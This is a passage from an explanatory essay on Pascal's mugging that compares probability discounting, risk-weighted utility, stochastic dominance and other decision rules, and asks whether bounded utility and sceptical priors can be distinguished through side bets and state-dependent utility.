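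## Changing the decision rule instead

In all three options, the agent maximises expected utility. An agent could instead keep its values and prior but combine them by a different rule. Beckstead and Thomas's proof does not rely on expected utility theory, so any such rule is still fanatical, timid or non-transitive. A new rule can at best make one of these drawbacks easier to accept.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

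Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, suggested in 1714 that we should treat very improbable cases as if they had no chance. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. An agent who follows it sets every probability below some threshold to zero and then maximises expected utility as usual. Kosonen calls this general approach probability discounting. She reports that Monton thinks rationality requires it, while Nicholas Smith thinks rationality only permits it.

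An agent who ignores outcomes with probability below 10^-6 values the St Petersburg game at 19 units, because every outcome from the twentieth toss on falls below that threshold. The agent also gives Bostrom's mugger nothing, however much he promises, because Pascal's credence in the promise is 10^-16. The agent needs neither a ceiling on utility nor a more sceptical prior.

It is timid, however. It would rather have a 1.0001-in-a-million chance of saving one person than a 0.9999-in-a-million chance of saving a googolplex of people. When the devil offers his deathbed tickets, this agent accepts 13,808 swaps and refuses the next one, whatever the reward. By then it has traded a guaranteed year of life for about one chance in a million of a vast number of years, so it will almost certainly die that night.

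### A threshold based on a lifetime

A threshold of 10^-6 is arbitrary. Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive one from the usual reason for caring about expected value, which is that gains average out over many similar bets. They don't average out when success is improbable enough, as in Pascal's deal with the mugger. If you accepted an offer with a 10^-21 probability of success every second for 60 years, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about two in a trillion. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect less than one success in all the deals of that kind you could make in your life.

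In his example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions.

| Action | Time | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected payoffs in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 |
| B | 3 | 10^-14 | 10^(Graham's number) | 3.3 × 10^-12 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 |

The agent ignores B because it doesn't expect B to ever pay off, even though Graham's number is far larger than 3^^^^3. Repeating A yields 2,000 units and repeating C yields 4,000, so the agent chooses C.

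Sotala admits that a cut-off of one expected payoff is probably too high, because people who used it would not wear seat belts. He suggests the cut-off could depend on the agent's attitude to risk, but he doesn't know how to set it. One reader replied that choosing a lower number just means declaring the level at which one will stop worrying. Another reader proposed an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people take tickets. Everyone receives a dollar except one randomly chosen "winner", who pays $20,000. People who ignore a one in 10,000 risk would all take tickets, and the organiser would make $10,001.

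Readers also objected that a disaster expected every 79.99 years could dominate the life of someone who lives 80 years, while one expected every 80.01 years would not matter to them at all. Reducing the weight on small probabilities gradually doesn't help if the disaster is bad enough because, as one reader pointed out, it only moves the jump, perhaps from once in 80 years to once in 8,000. That reader thought the solution would have to involve something like bounded utility.

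### One risk or four

With any threshold, the risks you ignore also depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 10^-6 and a path through a quarry carries a 2 × 10^-6 risk that a falling rock will kill you. This is above the threshold, so you take it into account. You then notice that the rock could fall from any of four ledges, and that each ledge accounts for a risk of 5 × 10^-7. All four risks are below the threshold, so you ignore them, although the path is as dangerous as before.

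The same thing happened in the St Petersburg game. Each outcome from the twentieth toss onward has a probability below 10^-6, but together they have a probability of 1.9 × 10^-6. A reader of Sotala's post imagined an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. If the risks are independent, the diet has a 63% chance of causing at least one disease, but someone who considers the diseases separately will ignore them all.

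Grouping all the possibilities that are equally good or bad would make the four falling rocks count as a single risk of death, but it doesn't help with a lottery described by Pruss (2022), in which every outcome has a different value. The lottery pays a whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number N, with equal probabilities. If N is two million, the average prize is about a million dollars, but each prize has a probability below 5 × 10^-7. An agent with a threshold of 10^-6 would ignore every prize.

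Perhaps the agent should instead limit the total probability of the possibilities it ignores to 10^-6. Pruss objects that this doesn't determine which possibilities to ignore. One answer, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes. In Pruss's lottery, this removes a couple of prizes at each end and hardly changes the average. In the quarry, the four deaths are all at the bad end and together exceed the threshold, so the agent can't ignore them all. Tail discounting therefore solves the problem of division, but it still has a sharp threshold.

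Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any procedure for separating the problematic small probabilities from the harmless ones leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Paying for what one already has

Kosonen's main objection to both tail discounting and the simple version is that they violate Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both cases. Discounters can violate this because mixing in the alternative can push one probability below the threshold and leave the other above it.

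Suppose an agent with a threshold of one in a million values money in proportion to its amount. It prefers a 50% chance of $1 billion over a certain $100 million. But it would rather have a 1.5-in-a-million chance of $100 million, which it values at $150, than a 0.75-in-a-million chance of $1 billion, which it treats as worthless.

This makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that takes its money and gives it nothing. The agent holds a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of $100 million. If it wins, it will be able to exchange the prize for an even chance of $1 billion, and it knows that it will do so. Its ticket therefore gives it a 0.75-in-a-million chance of $1 billion, which it ignores. So it pays a dollar for a ticket that has the same chance of $100 million but doesn't allow the exchange. It could have had the same chance for free by keeping the original ticket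 and turning down the exchange.

The agent could avoid this trade by ignoring its future choices when it compares tickets. But suppose it starts with the 0.75-in-a-million chance of $1 billion. It will pay to switch to the better chance of $100 million, and if it wins, it will pay again to exchange the money for an even chance of $1 billion. Its overall chance of $1 billion is the same as if it had kept the first ticket, but it has to pay fees.

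It could also resolve in advance to keep the $100 million. Kosonen grants that this works here, but she shows that such resolve can be disastrous when something bad might happen. Suppose there is a 2-in-a-million chance that the agent will have to choose between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 49% chance of a catastrophe and a 51% chance of a penny. If this choice doesn't arise, the agent gets a penny anyway. At the start, a plan to gamble has a 0.98-in-a-million chance of leading to the catastrophe, which the agent ignores. A plan to refuse has a 2-in-a-million chance of yielding nothing, which the agent doesn't ignore. So it plans to gamble. If the choice arises, a resolute agent will accept a 49% chance of the catastrophe for a chance at a penny, however terrible the catastrophe is. Even an agent without such resolve would bind itself to this plan if it could.

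She argues that two other policies also fail. The agent could refuse any step that might lead it, through its own later preferences, to a plan it would not have chosen initially. But in the original pump, keeping the ticket and trading it both lead to such plans, so the policy doesn't help the agent choose between them. The agent could instead refuse to pay for anything available more cheaply, but an exploiter can get round this by making the new ticket's chance of winning slightly different from the old one's.

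A discounter can reply that it never really had the option of keeping the $100 million, because it knew it would exchange the prize. Kosonen answers that this is no defence because the agent's own preferences took the option away. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), she concludes that the money-pump argument makes discounting much less plausible.

This objection is weak coming from fanatics, since they can be exploited too. In an earlier example, Pascal was willing to pay to stop the mugger from offering him a coin toss he knew he would accept. But that example required a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, while a few tickets are enough to exploit a discounter.

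### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory reweights probabilities without necessarily setting any to zero. The agent starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at 0.25 × 100 = 25 units instead of 50.

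The mugger has to promise a cautious agent more. Pascal's credence of 10^-16 gets a weight of 10^-32, so a promise of 10^18 happy days is worth 10^-14 of a day to him. But a promise of 10^33 days is worth ten days, and he hands over the wallet. A St Petersburg game that pays 2, 4, 8, … units is worth 3 units to this agent, but one that pays 4, 16, 64, … is worth 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + …, which is infinite. If r(p) is above zero whenever p is, and utility is unbounded, the agent is fanatical.

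Caution also makes threats more effective. If the mugger threatens a loss of L with probability p, the agent with r(p) = p² gives the loss a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², or about 2p when p is small. It will pay about twice as much to avoid the threat as an expected utility maximiser would.

The agent could set r(p) to zero for small values of p, but it would then be discounting small probabilities, which makes it timid. A ceiling on utility would also make it timid. Beckstead and Thomas say that risk-weighted theories can be timid or reckless. These theories also violate Independence, and Kosonen says that much of her argument extends to other views that violate it. Risk-weighting can represent attitudes to risk that expected utility theory excludes, but it doesn't avoid the choice that the mugger presents.

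### Dominance with an uncertain background

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, requires only that an agent respect stochastic dominance, the first premise of the Indus Valley argument.

This seems far too weak. A 99% chance of $1 million doesn't stochastically dominate a certain dollar, because the certain dollar is more likely to leave you with at least a dollar. But Tarsney points out that people usually care about a total that their choice only partly determines. A young person choosing an investment fund cares about her wealth at retirement, which also depends on her other assets. Someone who wants the world to go well cares about the total amount of value in it. Her choice doesn't affect most of that value, and she is very uncertain how much there is.

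Suppose she can either save one person for certain or take a chance p of saving V people. For any given level of total value, saving one person brings the world up to that level only if the rest of the world falls short of it by no more than one life. The long shot does so if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by no more than V lives. If she is so uncertain about the rest of the world that every shortfall up to V lives is about equally likely, a shortfall of at most V lives is about V times as likely as a shortfall of at most one. The long shot is therefore more likely to bring the world up to the level if p × V is greater than 1, which is also the condition for it to have the higher expected value.

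This reasoning fails when V exceeds the range over which the rest of the world might plausibly vary. The long shot then already covers almost every possible shortfall, so increasing V adds practically nothing, and no reward can make up for a p that is too small.

For example, suppose that an agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world has the same shape as in the Indus Valley case, but that each additional life's worth of value is only one part in a billion less likely than the one before. A one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people then stochastically dominates saving one person for certain, but a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving a googolplex people doesn't. If the agent would lose only the mugger's five dollars, equivalent to 0.001 lives, she may refuse any promise she thinks has a probability below one in a trillion. Tarsney has suggested a threshold of around one in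 a billion for practical purposes.

The long shot dominates only if the background distribution has thick tails. If the distribution is a bell curve, then at levels far below its centre, larger shortfalls are so much less likely than small ones that the long shot gains almost nothing from covering the larger ones. The certain option then has the better chance of reaching those levels.

With the thick-tailed background in the example, the long shot is at least as likely as the certain option to reach every level exactly when

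p × (1 − e^(−V/10^9)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/10^9).

An expected utility maximiser with the smooth ceiling and k = 10^9 would make the same comparison. The agent's uncertainty about the universe replaces the ceiling on her utility and likewise leads to timidity. If she can save seven billion people for certain, she need not accept a 0.1% risk of saving nobody, however many people the gamble might save.

Tarsney's view is easier to accept than a ceiling for two reasons. The value of k comes from how uncertain the agent is about the world, so she doesn't have to decide how many lives she can care about. The view also permits her to accept gambles that a ceiling would require her to refuse. Tarsney thinks this is right because devoting one's life to a long shot seems optional rather than irrational.

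The same permissiveness means that the agent may also pay the mugger. Tarsney's principle permits someone to give away everything she owns for a one in 10^100 chance of a vast reward. Her obligations under the principle also depend on how much she knows about remote places and times. If astronomers narrowed down the amount of value in distant galaxies, she could become free to refuse gambles that she previously had to accept. Tarsney defends this consequence, but it resembles the one that Wilkinson finds absurd in the Indus Valley case. The result also doesn't help someone who cares only about the difference she makes, since she ignores the background value.

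### Decision theory as an optional tool

Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, suggests in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that Beckstead and Thomas overlooked an alternative to accepting fanaticism, timidity or non-transitivity: one can refuse to apply formal decision theory to cases with extremely small probabilities. He sees the theory as a model of rational choice, and models distort what they represent. Physicists successfully use both quantum mechanics and general relativity, although nobody has reconciled them. Similarly, he thinks people can use expected utility for ordinary decisions and disregard its results when probabilities become extremely small. He declines to give an exact threshold because he thinks the boundary is vague.

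Schwitzgebel adds that the theory may already fail for everyday actions. He and Jacob Barandes argue that, under standard physics, almost everything we do probably has infinitely many good and bad consequences. If we don't discount the distant future, the expected value of any action is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that formalism isn't the problem, because any dispositions someone has about how to respond to the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, whether or not anyone writes them down as a theory. He thinks that if there is no right answer, rationality itself must fail in these cases.

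Schwitzgebel replied that he can reasonably refuse to commit in advance. He thinks he should accept the first swap and reject the ticket at the far end, and he doesn't know what he should do in between. If he met the devil and believed the offers, the experience would upset so many of his assumptions that he can't predict how he would react. He isn't sure that someone who lived for 10^500 years would still be him in the relevant sense, or that the value of those years would simply add up.

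This is a reasonable description of how people cope, and it explains why a person can refuse the mugger without a theory. But Chappell is right that it doesn't escape the trilemma. When the devil makes an offer, a person has to accept or refuse it, and the resulting series of choices has one of the three patterns. The description also doesn't help someone who needs to settle a policy beforehand. Sotala wrote his post partly because he thought anyone building an AI system to maximise expected utility would have to solve the problem first.

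### Votes, seat belts and reactors

People act on small probabilities all the time, and any rule that dismisses the mugger has to allow this. Kokotajlo's series *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* compares several ordinary precautions with longtermist projects, which aim to improve the far future, often by reducing the risk of human extinction. He uses AI safety research as his main example because he considers it the most speculative of these projects.

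| Conduct | Event | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for a US president | One vote changes the result | 10^-7 |
| Wearing a seat belt for 100 miles | The belt saves the wearer's life | 10^-6 |
| Running an existing nuclear reactor for a year | Core damage | 10^-5 |
| Running one of the newest designs for a year | Core damage | 10^-7 |
| Becoming an AI safety researcher | That person prevents an existential catastrophe | 10^-4 to 10^-8 |

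Kokotajlo concludes that it is hard to find a view that undermines the longtermist projects without also undermining voting, seat belts or safer reactors. A threshold of 10^-6 would excuse people from voting and from wearing seat belts on short drives. A threshold of 10^-9 would preserve everything in the table, including the research, and still rule out a mugger's promise with a probability of 10^-16.

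The estimates for research are much less certain than the others, since they come from simple models with made-up inputs. Some critics think a probability of 10^-67 is as plausible as one of 10^-18. Kokotajlo replies that even a very rough calculation is better than intuition here. He estimates that if you pointed at the White House lawn on three occasions, the chance of a meteor landing there each time would be about 10^-66, and he argues that becoming a researcher is surely more likely to save the world than that. He accepts that if the true probability were around 10^-20, one could reject the research and keep the ordinary precautions, but that would be a disagreement about the facts rather than about how to treat small probabilities.

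Seat belts raise the problem of division again. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the risk of death at roughly one in a million for a drive of 500 miles and one in a billion for a single mile. Someone who ignores risks below one in a billion might wear a seat belt if they considered the whole journey, but not if they decided afresh at each mile. Sotala's approach avoids this by adding up a lifetime of driving. At 10,000 miles a year for 60 years, and with Kokotajlo's figures, a seat belt can be expected to save its wearer's life 0.006 times. Someone with a cut-off of 0.001 would therefore still count the benefit of seat belts, but would ignore the chance of deciding an election, since a person who votes in 15 presidential elections can expect to decide about 0.0000015 of them.

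One could instead evaluate everyone's votes together, or everyone's driving. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people praise careful safety inspectors, although a single sloppy inspection would probably do no harm. But if inspectors' work can be evaluated together, so can the work of researchers trying to prevent extinction.

It also matters whether an agent ignores improbable outcomes or improbable ways of making a difference. In a close election, a vote might raise the better candidate's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.5000001. Neither candidate's victory is improbable, so an agent that ignores only improbable outcomes still gives the vote its full value. So does the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², since 0.5000001² exceeds 0.5² by about 10^-7, the same as the increase in probability. Only an agent that ignores the improbable case of a tie among the other votes has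 a reason to stay at home.

Reducing the risk of extinction resembles voting in this respect, if extinction and a long future both have a substantial probability. Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. The mugger can't use the same defence, because a googolplex of people are extremely unlikely to be rescued whether or not the agent pays him.

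## Whether the first two options are really different

A ceiling on utility and a sceptical prior both limit the product of probability and utility, and an expected utility maximiser's choices depend only on these products. So an agent that cares little about the mugger's googol of lives may behave exactly like one that doubts they are at stake. If these are two descriptions of the same agent, scope insensitivity and wishful thinking may be the same fault.

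### One set of choices, two descriptions

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest. Paying him has a utility of 500 if he is honest and −1 if he is a fraud, while refusing has a utility of 0 either way. Now suppose we divide the probability that he is honest by 1,000 and multiply the utility of every outcome in which he is honest by 1,000.

| | He is honest | He is a fraud | Total |
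|---|---|---|---|
| **First description:** probability | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Utility of paying | 500 | −1 | |
| Probability × utility | 0.5 | −0.999 | −0.499 |
| **Second description:** probability | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.999001 |
| Utility of paying | 500,000 | −1 | |
| Probability × utility | 0.5 | −0.999 | −0.499 |

The agent refuses under both descriptions. The probabilities in the second description no longer add up to 1, so we have to divide them by 0.999001. This multiplies the expected utility of every act by the same number, about 1.001, so it can't change which act is best.

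Learning doesn't separate the two descriptions either. Suppose the mugger performs a feat that has a probability of 50% if he is honest and 0.5% if he is a fraud. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the feat in that state, then divides by a constant to make the total 1. Before that division, paying is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.245 under both descriptions, so the agent now pays. It gives the mugger a 9% chance of being honest under the first description and a 0.01% chance under the second. More evidence would change these percentages, but the agent would always choose the same act under both descriptions.

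Yudkowsky imagined someone who sees the hole in the sky and pays, but still insists that the mugger is almost certainly lying. Her payment alone doesn't show that she believes this, because she might think he is probably honest but care little about what happens if he is.

### What bets reveal about beliefs

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world is actual. In 1961 Jacques Drèze studied the problem this creates for measuring beliefs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives the general form of the rescaling above and illustrates the problem with a case from Robert Aumann's letter to Savage.

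Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but if she dies he will enjoy everything half as much. A dollar if the operation succeeds is therefore worth as much to him as two dollars if it fails. Someone who watched him bet and assumed that a dollar was always worth the same to him would conclude that he thought she had a two-in-three chance of surviving. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he wouldn't bet any money on her dying, and the observer would conclude that he thought her death was impossible.

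In both versions, Mr Smith satisfies all of Savage's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the usual result, that an agent who obeys such axioms has a unique probability function. Baccelli points out that the function is unique only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Without that assumption, an agent who won't bet on an event may be sure that it won't happen, or may not care what they receive if it does. Similarly, someone who cared only about universes in which God exists would act just like someone who was certain that God exists.

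Savage answered by including the state in the description of the prize, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Savage's theory then requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails.

### A side bet with an ordinary prize

The rescaling multiplies the value of everything in the honest state, including a dollar spent on lunch. Ordinary versions of the first two options don't do this, so we can distinguish them with a bet on something trivial.

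Suppose the mugger promises Clare and Leo he will save a googol lives for five dollars. Clare gives this a probability of 10^-10 and counts lives only up to a million, a low ceiling that keeps the arithmetic simple. Leo counts every life, but his leverage penalty brings the probability down to 10^-104. The promise is worth 10^-4 lives to each of them. If $5,000 saves a life, they would both pay up to 50 cents, so both refuse.

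Now a reliable third party offers them a ticket that pays one dollar if the mugger is honest. Clare should pay up to one ten-billionth of a dollar for it, and Leo up to 10^-104 dollars. Nobody can pay such amounts, but we can compare this ticket with one that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads many times in a row. Clare prefers the coin ticket at 33 heads but switches to the mugger ticket at 34. Leo still prefers the coin ticket at 345 heads. At least one defender of sceptical priors accepts this consequence, and would rather have a prize depend on a coin landing heads 1,000 times in a row than on the mugger telling the truth.

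If the mugger had offered to save only a thousand people, Clare would have paid roughly the same for the ticket, but Leo would have paid far more. Leo's willingness to bet a dollar on the mugger's honesty depends on how many lives the mugger promises to save, which is why critics say Leo lets his values set his beliefs.

Another question reveals Clare's ceiling. Suppose Leo and Clare can each leave the mugger an instruction that takes effect only if he is honest. He can save a trillion people for certain, or toss a coin and save 100 trillion on heads and nobody on tails. Leo tells him to toss the coin, and Clare tells him not to. Their answers don't depend on how likely he is to be honest. Rescaling can't remove this disagreement, because it multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number, so Leo still values saving 100 trillion people 100 times as much as saving a trillion, while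 Clare still values it no more.

A ceiling on utility and a sceptical prior are therefore interchangeable when each hypothesis puts a single fixed prize at stake and nobody offers side bets. The mugger's original offer meets both conditions, so an agent's response to it doesn't show whether the agent has a ceiling or a sceptical prior.

### What a dollar is worth if the mugger is honest

The side bet measures belief only if a dollar is worth the same whether or not the mugger is honest. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives everyday reasons to doubt such assumptions. If you would rather receive one dollar if there is no hyperinflation than ten dollars if there is, that doesn't mean you think hyperinflation has a probability below 10%, because ten dollars buys very little when it happens. Someone who wants to improve the future also values a dollar more in a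 world where it can change more.

Both problems can arise with the mugger. If he is honest, the street may be part of a simulation whose operator can produce anything, and a dollar may be worthless there. We could then infer nothing about belief from a low price for the ticket, as with Mr Smith. A dollar may instead be worth far too much. Suppose the ticket pays five dollars in time to hand them to the mugger, and neither Clare nor Leo has any other cash to give him. Clare values the ticket at 10^-10 × 10^6 lives and Leo at 10^-104 × 10^100 lives. Both values come to 50 cents, so the side bet no longer distinguishes Clare from Leo.

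A prize that must be consumed on the spot avoids this difficulty, and Matolcsi considers betting pieces of chocolate. But the value of chocolate can depend on how many copies of the eater there are, which matters if the mugger runs simulations. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory after each waking. Her bets imply a probability of 1/3 for heads if she values two identical pieces twice as much as one, but about 0.382 if she thinks the second piece adds nothing.

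Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for a bet on hyperinflation. If the bet is on whether we live in a simulation, however, it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside it. An extra planet might also be worth less in a universe already full of life, which is an especially serious problem for Clare if her ceiling applies to the total value of the world. If the mugger's world contains a googol people, one more planet would add practically nothing, so she would pay very little for a ticket that produced one there and would look as sceptical as Leo. Betting on lunch works better for her, as long as she values her own lunch separately from the number of lives.

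### Preferences about imaginary lotteries

Economists have looked for a method that doesn't need a prize of constant value. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also use the preferences an agent would have if the states had stipulated probabilities, and require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with them.

We could ask Clare and Leo to imagine that a fair coin determines whether the mugger is honest. Clare would then value his promise at half a million lives and Leo at half a googol, so they value its fulfilment at 10^6 and 10^100 lives. Both value the actual offer at 10^-4 lives. Dividing the value of the offer by the value of its fulfilment gives probabilities of 10^-10 for Clare and 10^-104 for Leo, without any assumption about dollars.

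According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of stipulated probability, but a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that result, using lotteries whose outcomes specify both a prize and a state.

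The drawback is that these preferences concern things the agent can't choose. Clare can decide whether to pay the mugger, but not how likely he is to be honest. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. Drèze's own approach used agents who can influence the event in question, such as an archer who can miss on purpose. That approach doesn't help here, because Clare and Leo can't make the mugger honest.

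So whether the two options always differ depends partly on what probabilities are. If they only summarise how an agent chooses, there may be no difference between a ceiling and a sceptical prior where no suitable side bet exists. If probabilities measure a real state of mind, Clare and Leo can differ in belief even when nobody could detect it from their behaviour.

### Caring more about some worlds than others

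Wei Dai, who argued against unbounded utility in the exchange behind *The Lifespan Dilemma*, suggests a more radical answer in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* He considers four things that the weights an agent gives to possible worlds might mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
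- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai's main worry is that the weights look arbitrary on every reading. Before seeing any evidence, an agent should know nothing, but any particular set of weights already contains information. Even a complexity prior depends on the programming language used to measure description length. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because we allow people's values, but not their beliefs, to be arbitrary in this way. On this reading, Leo's penalty means he cares very little about worlds in which five dollars can save a googol people.

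A commenter in a forum discussion used weights of this kind to defend bounded utility against another participant's objection that utility should be proportional to the number of lives. The commenter proposed that a human life should count in proportion to its "measure of existence", which is about 2^-K if the life takes K bits to describe. On this view, the total measure of human life across all possible worlds is finite. Utility then has diminishing returns in the number of lives but is roughly proportional to their total measure.

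This follows from how long the description of a life has to be. Matolcsi notes that a program that reproduces one person's observations must specify that person's place in the universe as well as the laws of nature. Picking out one person among N takes about log₂ N bits, or 332 bits if N is a googol. If the laws take K bits, each person has a measure of about 2^-K/N, and all N people together have a measure of about 2^-K, however large N is.

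A complexity prior with a leverage penalty gives the same formula. Leo divides by N because he is unlikely to be the person N others depend on, while the commenter does so because each of those others counts for less. The division makes almost no difference in ordinary choices, since people on Earth have similar measures.

### Does this answer the two charges?

If the weights measure how much someone cares about each world, the charge of wishful thinking seems to disappear. Ada and Ben, who had the same evidence but disagreed about the mugger's powers, would no longer disagree about any fact. They would differ only in how much they care about each world.

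But a commenter on Dai's post asked why, in that case, one shouldn't adopt a "wishful-thinking" prior and care only about worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people also care about the other worlds. He asked whether the commenter, on learning that all possible worlds were real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, he already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this a good point. Dai's reply explains why most people don't have such a prior, but it doesn't show that someone who had one would be making a mistake. Matolcsi resists a purely subjective view of probability for a similar reason. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, we think he is wrong, not just that his tastes differ from ours.

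The commenter's agent also faces a form of the scope insensitivity charge, even though it doesn't ignore large numbers as such. It gives each of the mugger's googol victims about a googolth of the weight it would give someone alone in an equally simple world. The victims suffer just as much, and they count for less only because so many others share their world. Anyone who objected to the ceiling because every life matters equally will object to this too.

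Treating weights as a measure of caring, then, mostly renames the choice between the two charges, but it does change what happens when the agent has doubts. If the leverage penalty is a belief, even a slight doubt about it makes the agent pay once the mugger promises enough, because probability theory requires the agent to average over the possibility that the penalty is mistaken. If the penalty is a value, the doubt is about whether every life should count equally wherever it is. Probability theory doesn't require anyone to average over moral views, so the agent can refuse the mugger by acting only on the view it finds most credible.
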